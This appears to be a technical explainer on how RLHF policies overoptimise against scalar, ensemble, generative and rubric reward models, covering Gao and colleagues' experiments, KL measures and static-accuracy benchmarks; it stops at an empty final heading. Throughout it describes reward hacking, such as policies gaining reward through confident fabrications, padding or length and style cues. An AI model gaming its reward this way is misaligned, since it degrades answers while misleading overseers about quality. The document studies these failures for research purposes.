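# How scalar, ensemble, generative and reasoning reward models hold up when a policy is optimised against them

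## Reward models, policies and overoptimisation: the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People read pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are responses to prompts.

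The reward model only approximates people's judgements, and it makes mistakes that they would not. A policy trained against it often improves for a while and then gets worse, even as its score from the reward model keeps rising. How soon the policy starts to get worse, and how much worse it gets, may depend on which of the several kinds of reward model is used.

### From comparisons to a score

One example is the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" with two responses. Response A says that yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, that gluten traps the gas in bubbles, and that extra salt speeds the process up. Response B reads, in full, "The yeast makes gas." Everything in A is right except the last point, since salt slows yeast down.

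A preference dataset holds a large number of such pairs, each with a mark for the winner. Getting from marks to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the standard framework for learning from pairs:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score. Suppose it gives A 1.7 and B 0.2. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that a person picks A. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if she picked A, and 1.70 if she knew about salt and picked B. Each training step adjusts the two scores to reduce the penalty, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave her choice a lower probability (in proportion to 0.18 in the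 first case and 0.82 in the second). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 1.7 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as a measure of quality. Static accuracy is agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of responses. It is easy to measure, but it does not show what happens once a policy starts producing its own responses.

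The model also assumes that people's preferences are transitive, that one number can capture everything they care about, and that it doesn't matter who did the labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, if half the labellers prefer brevity and half prefer detail, a single score can only reflect some average of the two.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only rank responses in the same order as the true reward. That is enough for picking the best of several responses. But reinforcement learning averages rewards over many responses, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order.

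### Optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model and involves no further training. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n searches harder for responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

The other methods change the policy's weights. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares the reward for a sampled response with the reward predicted by another network, the value function. It then makes the tokens of better-than-predicted responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Once a token's probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, PPO stops raising or lowering it further until the next batch of samples.

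Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's limit on each update but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

The original, offline form of direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Online DPO uses an evaluator to compare new responses during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the current policy produces two responses, a language model picks the better one, and the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A scalar reward model can also pick the better response, but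 the policy then learns only which response scored higher, not by how much.

In all three training methods, the policy generating the responses keeps changing, but the reward model usually does not. The comparisons used to train the reward model typically come from one fixed source, often the starting model's responses. According to *D2PO* (2024), the reward signal may therefore degrade as the policy's responses become less like those from that source.

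### How far the policy has moved

The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, with π as the optimised policy and π₀ as its starting point:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y sampled from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a typical response from the new policy is 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is about log 100, or 4.6 nats. Engineers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting the starting model's log-probability for each response from the policy's.

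Training runs often subtract a multiple β of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off, in which the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the two answers about bread, with a gap of 1.5 and β at 0.5, A's odds against B rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. Halving β raises the factor to about 400. The false remark about salt also becomes more common, because it is part of A.

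Best-of-n has a formula of its own:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression above comes from ranking all possible responses by score, with each rank u between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n samples multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the expression is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses kept. It equals 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes 60,000 samples per prompt.

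Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can produce the better output every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit. The error is small when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. If no response has a starting probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so with n = 16 and δ at one in a million it stays below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore usually accurate for paragraphs of free text but can be far too high for yes-or-no answers.

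A more serious limit is that KL is a fair measure of optimisation only within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for both optimisation and overoptimisation. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either score. So 8 nats from PPO and 8 nats from best-of-n represent different amounts of optimisation.

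### The kinds of reward model

Response A, with its mistake about salt, can go through each kind in turn. The scores are invented.

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output head that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. If it gives an answer to a chemistry question a score of 1.7, we cannot tell from that score how much comes from the chemistry and how much from the answer's length or confident tone.

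An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward. Three scalar models might score A at 1.7, 1.5 and 0.2. A designer could use the mean, 1.13. A more cautious designer might use the minimum, 0.2, or the mean minus a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. If all three models had missed the mistake about salt, that would be a shared error, and no rule for combining their scores would reveal it.

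A generative reward model generates its assessment as text, given judging instructions, the prompt and one or more responses. A short-verdict judge outputs only a score or choice, with no reasoning first. For example, if the instructions ask for a mark out of ten, it outputs "8" for response A.

A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. It might go through the yeast, the gas and the gluten, note that salt slows fermentation, and then output 5. Lambert uses the example of MT-Bench, a test of chat models whose judge prompt calls for a short explanation and then a verdict for one assistant, the other, or a tie.

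A rubric reward adds up a judge's verdicts on a written list of criteria. For the bread question, the criteria might be that the response names yeast, names carbon dioxide, explains what gluten does, and avoids false claims. A meets all but the last and earns 0.75, as would a response with the same three merits and a far worse falsehood. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a property of every evaluator in use, because each compresses many qualities into a simple score and quite different responses end up with the same one. Adding criteria reduces this compression but doesn't eliminate it.

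Lambert reports that generative judges tend to score lower than the older kind of reward model on reward-model benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of examples, and a judge that scores lower on them could still be better to train a policy against.

### Overoptimisation, reward hacking and the shape of the curve

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that a policy is optimised against. The gold reward is the score from the evaluator that an experiment treats as the truth. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies against scalar reward models, the gold reward rose and then fell, following curves that short formulas could fit. Overoptimisation is the stage after the gold reward peaks, when it falls as the proxy reward keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the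 same task. An overoptimised policy can earn high proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward measures something slightly different from what people wanted.

Reward hacking is a wider term than overoptimisation. It means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, whether or not quality rose first. Anyone choosing a reward model needs to distinguish the two, although Wang and colleagues list overoptimisation among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. A policy that learns to explain things more fully, but also to end each answer with a confident fabrication, is hacking the reward. Its answers may still be improving on balance, in which case overoptimisation has not begun. Another policy might hack the reward by padding its answers, and get worse from the first training step without ever having improved.

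A gap between proxy and gold reward does not always make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues analyse a toy case where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses by proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires a different kind of noise or some other mechanism. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism in which strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

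The peak is the point at which the gold reward is highest. A richer reward model could change the curve in three ways. It could move the peak later, so that the policy can be optimised further before the gold reward starts to fall. It could raise the peak, so that the best policy reached during optimisation is better. It could also slow the decline after the peak, so that optimising too far does less harm.

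Gold reward can peak later in training without peaking higher. For example, it might peak at 4 nats with one reward model and at 8 nats with another, with the same training method and the same gold reward at both peaks. A developer who can check quality during training and stop in time gains nothing from the second model, since she gets an equally good policy after a longer run. If a developer can't check and must fix the length of the run in advance, the second model gives him much more room for error. For him, how fast gold reward falls after the peak may matter more than how high the peak is.

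A curve that never falls is harder to interpret. The reward model may have prevented overoptimisation, the run may have ended before the peak, or the gold evaluator may share the proxy's errors. For example, if the evaluator also rewards the false claim that salt speeds up yeast, its score will keep rising while the answers get worse.

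## Building a test in which the true reward is known

Plotting a curve of gold reward requires trusted scores for responses from every stage of optimisation. People could supply them, but this would take a very large number of comparisons. If people prefer one checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) to another 52% of the time, telling that apart from an even split takes about 2,400 comparisons, so a study of ten reward models with twenty checkpoints each would need nearly half a million. Gao and colleagues avoided human labels for much the same reasons, and instead treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. Most later studies of overoptimisation do the same, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

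### The procedure

1. Choose a gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues took the reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the policy and have the gold evaluator mark the better one in each pair. They collected 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for validation.
3. Train the proxy reward models on those marks. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
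4. Optimise a fresh copy of the policy against each proxy, saving checkpoints along the way. With best-of-n, each value of n serves as a checkpoint.
5. Score every checkpoint's responses with both the proxy and the gold evaluator, and plot the two averages against KL divergence.

The proxies learn from the gold evaluator's choices, not from its scores, just as an ordinary reward model learns from people's choices. The optimisation does not use the gold score either.

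Scores from different reward models have no common zero or unit. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores to average zero for the starting policy, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled the proxies to match the gold evaluator's confidence on a validation set. They did all of this after the runs, so it could not affect which responses best-of-n selected.

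### Choices in the design

The gold evaluator is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that using a small proxy for a large gold model reproduces this gap. A proxy with the same size and starting weights as the gold evaluator might copy it almost exactly, and so look safer than it would if it had to learn human preferences.

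Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a design that needed fewer resources and kept the gold and proxy models the same size. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold evaluator with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold–proxy pairs. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. The set of proxies was almost the same in both cases, so whether a decline appeared depended heavily on the choice of gold evaluator.

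Labels can be clean or noisy. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, but human labellers often disagree. An experimenter can imitate this disagreement by flipping, say, 25% of the labels at random. A proxy that reproduced the gold ranking perfectly would agree with only 75% of its training labels. The Bradley–Terry penalty would push the proxy's score gap for any pair towards log 3, about 1.1, however different the two responses were.

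Random flips are still a crude imitation of human disagreement. They change the labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, though people disagree mostly about close ones. Drawing each label from the gold evaluator's own Bradley–Terry probability would fix that, but Gao and colleagues tried it and got noisier results. Neither method produces a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, and a policy can exploit a consistent bias much more easily than scattered mistakes.

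The gold results can be absolute scores or Elo ratings. In Elo, a rating system from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other; a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of games. Here the checkpoints are the players and the gold evaluator decides each game, so Elo suits an evaluator that can compare responses but not score them. The choice between scores and ratings can change the conclusion. If a late checkpoint's answers are better than an earlier one's by 0.2 on 80% of prompts and worse by 2 on the rest, its mean score is 0.24 lower, yet it wins 80% of games between the two and its Elo rating is about 240 points higher. Elo ratings can therefore hide a decline that consists of rare, severe failures, though a few extreme scores can distort a mean.

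A control run trains the policy on the gold reward directly, with all other settings unchanged. If the control also stalls, the fault lies in the optimiser or the policy rather than in the proxy. The control also supplies a scale. Wen and colleagues divide the gold reward that a policy gained from training on the proxy by the gain in the control run. If the control gains 2.0 and the proxy run gains 1.2, the proxy kept 60% of the available improvement. (They present this as a measure of "regret", although a higher value is better.)

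Finally, an experimenter can add a second evaluator from another model family, or one that isn't a language model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) worked on maths problems, so they could check a gold reward model against the correctness of the final answers. They reached much the same conclusions about which tests of a reward model were informative whichever reference they used. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the second reference usually has to be another model.

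### When the gold score is wrong

Suppose a response has true quality q, and the gold evaluator scores it q + s, where s is an undeserved bonus for confident phrasing. A proxy trained on the gold evaluator's choices will learn something like q + s + e, where e is the proxy's own error. Because both scores include s, comparing them reveals only e, and the gold score can keep rising through s while the answers get worse.

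The procedure can therefore expose only the errors a proxy makes in copying its gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their setup does not capture the overoptimisation that arises when labels fail to match what people want, for instance when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. They also warn that results may not carry over to real settings because different reward models' errors may be substantially correlated.

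A second evaluator helps if it does not give the same bonus, because its scores will start to fall while the first evaluator's keep rising. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, caution that a judge from a different family may not make independent errors, and they treat a comparison across families as a sensitivity check rather than proof.

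Random noise in the gold evaluator does little harm to a curve, because noise unrelated to the responses averages out over many prompts. But it matters when researchers use the gold score to check whether several judges make the same mistakes, which largely determines whether combining them will help.

Afrin and Shihab show why. Leaving aside constant offsets, judge j gives a response the score q + eⱼ. Nobody can observe q, so an analyst subtracts a reference score q + η, where η is the reference's noise, and is left with eⱼ − η as the judge's apparent error. The same η is in every judge's apparent error. If it is independent of the judges' real errors, the covariance between two judges j and k comes out as:

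Cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + Var(η)

If two judges have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, and the reference has noise with a variance of 0.5, the judges' apparent errors have variances of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5. The apparent errors therefore have a correlation of 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. The noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Measuring how much the judges disagree would not expose the mistake, because the noise, η, cancels when one apparent error is subtracted from another.

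The correction needs two references with separate noise, η₁ and η₂. The analyst measures one judge's error against the first reference and the other judge's error against the second:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ)

In the example this gives zero, as it should. Applying it to a single judge (j = k) gives the judge's true error variance of 1. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the corrected estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level.

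Afrin and Shihab validated the correction only in simulation. It assumes that the errors of the two references are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. If both references reward confident phrasing, for example, the corrected result will still contain that bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. When they compared two held-out references from different model families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the two references tended to reverse each other's rankings, so they cannot both be good measures of quality there, and the formula does not help to decide which one to trust.

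### What static accuracy predicts

Even when a model replaces people, this kind of test requires optimising at least one policy for each reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run the gold standard but say it is prohibitively expensive, so they try to predict its result from cheaper tasks. The most common cheap measure is static accuracy.

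Wen and colleagues compared accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs, with the share of the control run's improvement that each policy kept. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Calibration error, another common measure, was nearly useless, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

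They also worked out what accuracy would imply in Gao and colleagues' toy case, where the proxy is the gold reward plus normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Several of their gold–proxy pairs fell well away from the predicted relationship between accuracy and the gold reward gained per point of proxy reward. Where the ranking mistakes occurred also mattered, and a count of wrongly ranked pairs leaves this out. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy further.

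Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on 14 publicly available reward models used for maths. They ran best-of-n with each model up to n = 1,024 on 500 problems, which took over 500,000 model inferences. They then fitted smooth curves to the proxy and gold rewards and divided the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve. They call the result the degree of overoptimisation, but it measures the gap between proxy and gold. A reward model therefore scores badly if the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, even if the gold reward never falls.

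They compared this measure with accuracy on 16 differently built test sets. For six of those sets, the table gives r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other. Here the correctness of the final answer stands in for gold reward, and the policy is a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
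| One, written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

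The first row is how RewardBench tests maths, and accuracy on it barely predicts what happens under optimisation. The correct solutions, written by people, averaged 219 tokens and the incorrect, machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the correct solution from its length or style without following the maths. Having GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions removed most of these differences. Using incorrect solutions from several models helped further, but restyling a single incorrect solution did not.

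A well-built static test can therefore be a good guide, at least for maths and best-of-n. Its usefulness for PPO is less certain. One test set had an r² near 0.9 with the degree of overoptimisation but only 0.74 with the performance of PPO-trained policies, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues conclude that nobody should design a benchmark purely to match their measure of overoptimisation.

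Any fixed test also goes out of date as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues sorted the responses from their training runs by whether every token could plausibly have come next in the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and the gold evaluator preferred the same one. The two agreed 75.91% of the time for responses that met this condition and 58.10% for those that did not, where guessing would score 50%. The share of responses that did not meet it grew during training, so a test-set accuracy of 76% would have described the reward model fairly at the start of the run but overstated its accuracy later.

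### Why a perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses the current policy is likely to produce. If the scores are nearly equal, policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO get only a weak training signal.

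Suppose a policy gives one of three answers, each a third of the time, and we have two reward models to choose from.

| Answer | Gold reward | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Model P ranks all three pairs correctly. Model Q gets one wrong because it scores the poor answer above the fair one. Only the ranking matters in best-of-2, so P does better, with an average gold reward of 0.72 compared with 0.61 for Q. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

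A basic policy gradient step changes each answer's logit (the number that sets its probability) by the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The good answer's logit rises by a third of 0.01 with P and by a third of 0.5 with Q. When the changes to all three answers are included, gold reward at first rises 25 times as fast with Q as with P, despite Q's mistake.

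The general result is a lower limit on training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the limit tenfold. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

Multiplying all of P's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage here, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can give nearly equal scores to the policy's usual responses if most of its range covers responses the policy almost never produces, such as gibberish. The training method also matters. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so in this example the updates from P and Q would be about the same size, and P would do better because it ranks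 responses more accurately.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for the other samples but does not divide by the spread. One reward model was a flattened copy of the gold reward, with perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on proxies with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low variance,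 and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy will not always correlate negatively with improvement.

In the same experiment, a control run trained the policy on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than the control run did, so a control run does not set an upper limit on what a proxy can achieve in a short run. In longer runs the advantage faded, because gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall.

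Policies optimised against accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The reward model that looks best can therefore change depending on whether gold reward is plotted against training steps or KL. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the best reward model also depended on the language model, so a leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot show which is best for a particular one.

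### A checklist for claims of robustness

- Find out what the gold evaluator is and what it has in common with the proxy. If they have the same base model or training data, a gold curve that keeps rising is weak evidence of quality.
- Look for a reference of another kind, such as an answer checker or a small human comparison. Four hundred human judgements between the supposed best checkpoint and the last one give a margin of about 5 percentage points, enough to catch a large decline.
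- Check that some weaker reward model in the same study did overoptimise. If none did, the optimisation may have been too gentle, or the gold evaluator may be unable to detect the damage.
- Read the horizontal axis. Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation across different methods, and equal training steps favour reward models with high variance.
- Ask how the experimenters chose the checkpoint they report. If they used the gold score to pick the peak, a developer without a gold score may not find it.
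- If the results are Elo ratings or win rates, ask for the mean score and the worst responses as well.
- See whether the training labels were clean, randomly flipped or human. Success with clean labels says little about labels that are biased in one direction.
- If the claim rests on static accuracy, ask which models wrote the test responses and whether length or style gives the answer away. Then ask for the accuracy on responses from late in training.
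- Check that the policy and the optimisation method resemble the ones you plan to use. A result for best-of-n may not hold for PPO, and a reward model that suits one policy may be nearly flat for another.

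## Training against a single scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is the simplest reward to train against. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how performance rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a range of these models. Their language models are from the GPT-3 generation, so their numbers are a historical baseline, but later studies have found the same pattern with other models and training methods.

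### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models that they had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Most runs optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using best-of-n or PPO. They left out the KL penalty except in the runs that tested it.

Gold reward averaged over many prompts rose, peaked and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing, though results on single prompts were more erratic. The table shows results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as best-of-n picked the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest from larger and larger samples.

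| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The riddle's usual answer is "a sponge". Best-of-n sampling selected this answer at n = 10 but no longer did by n = 30, because the proxy reward model scored worse answers higher. The gold evaluator, which the experiment treated as ground truth, was also wrong on this riddle, since it ranked "a pothole" above "a sponge".

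### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. With gold reward set to zero at the start, the averaged curves fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

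The coefficients α and β come from fitting each curve. A larger α means more gold reward at a given distance, and a larger β means the curve bends down sooner. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. The values can't be compared between the two methods, since β multiplies d in one formula and log d in the other.

Neither formula is derived from theory; Gao and colleagues tried several and kept those that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

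The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much less well.

They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward. It grew roughly in line with d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and the fits they tried underestimated it at high KL. Proxy reward climbs steadily through the point where gold reward peaks, so a developer can't locate that peak from the proxy score alone.

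### Where the peak falls

Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives:

d = α / 2β, with height α² / 4β

(In their plot of predicted maximum scores, Gao and colleagues label the maximum as α/2β, but that is the peak's position, not its height.)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives:

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β times that d

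The invented coefficients in the table illustrate what these expressions imply. In each pair of rows, β halves and α stays at 1. The step counts are based on an assumed peak at 1,000 steps for the reinforcement learning run with β = 0.5.

| Method | β | KL at peak | Gold reward at peak | Optimisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | n of about 1,400 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 25 nats | 2.5 | n of about 2 × 10¹¹ |
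| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 1,000 steps |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 nats | 5.0 | 7,400 steps |

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the peak gold reward in theory, but reaching that peak would require an infeasible 200 billion samples per prompt. In practice, the gain is higher gold reward at smaller n. At n = 1,400, the reward model with half the β gives a gold reward of 1.88 instead of 1.25, and at n = 60,000 it gives 2.16. Its gold reward would still be rising at the end of any feasible experiment, so a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that it doesn't overoptimise.

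Making n too large in best-of-n also reduces gold reward only slightly in this example. With β = 0.2, increasing n from 1,400 to 60,000 lowers gold reward from 1.25 to 1.16, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

Reinforcement learning increases the distance d much faster. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The later peak in the table is at 7.4 times the distance of the earlier one, so reaching it takes about 7.4 times as many steps. That requires much more compute but is possible, provided the formula still holds at such a high KL.

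Reinforcement learning can train the policy past this later peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance, whatever the coefficients, so the run that peaks at 1,000 steps has lost its whole gain by about 2,700. A better scalar reward model can move the decline beyond the range that best-of-n reaches. With reinforcement learning, it makes the peak later and higher, but the developer still has to find the peak.

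Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies held up better under optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a lower β makes the gold score peak later and higher. The trend was regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict peak gold scores from reward model size.

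More training data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693. On validation pairs, training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

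The 2,000-comparison threshold was not much lower for larger proxies than for small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues say it may be specific to their setup. They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could estimate a proxy's robustness without optimising a policy against it.

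Policy size mattered less than they expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites these results for the effect of policy size, although two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

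A KL penalty is a common defence against overoptimisation, but in these runs it helped no more than early stopping. At any given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy reward than those trained without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made KL level off sooner, so gold reward settled at about the value an unpenalised run had at the same KL. A developer therefore still has to know roughly where gold reward peaks to set the penalty, as she would to choose a stopping point.

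Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the growth of KL and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model at intervals. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their formula would predict if a run covered the same total distance d in k equal rounds:

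R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented case with β = 0.5, four rounds would raise gold reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The calculation assumes that each new reward model has the same coefficients as the last and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. It fails when there are too many rounds, because each round is then so short that it falls in the region near the start where the formula is wrong, and the predicted gain grows without limit as rounds are added.

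### Why gold reward falls at all

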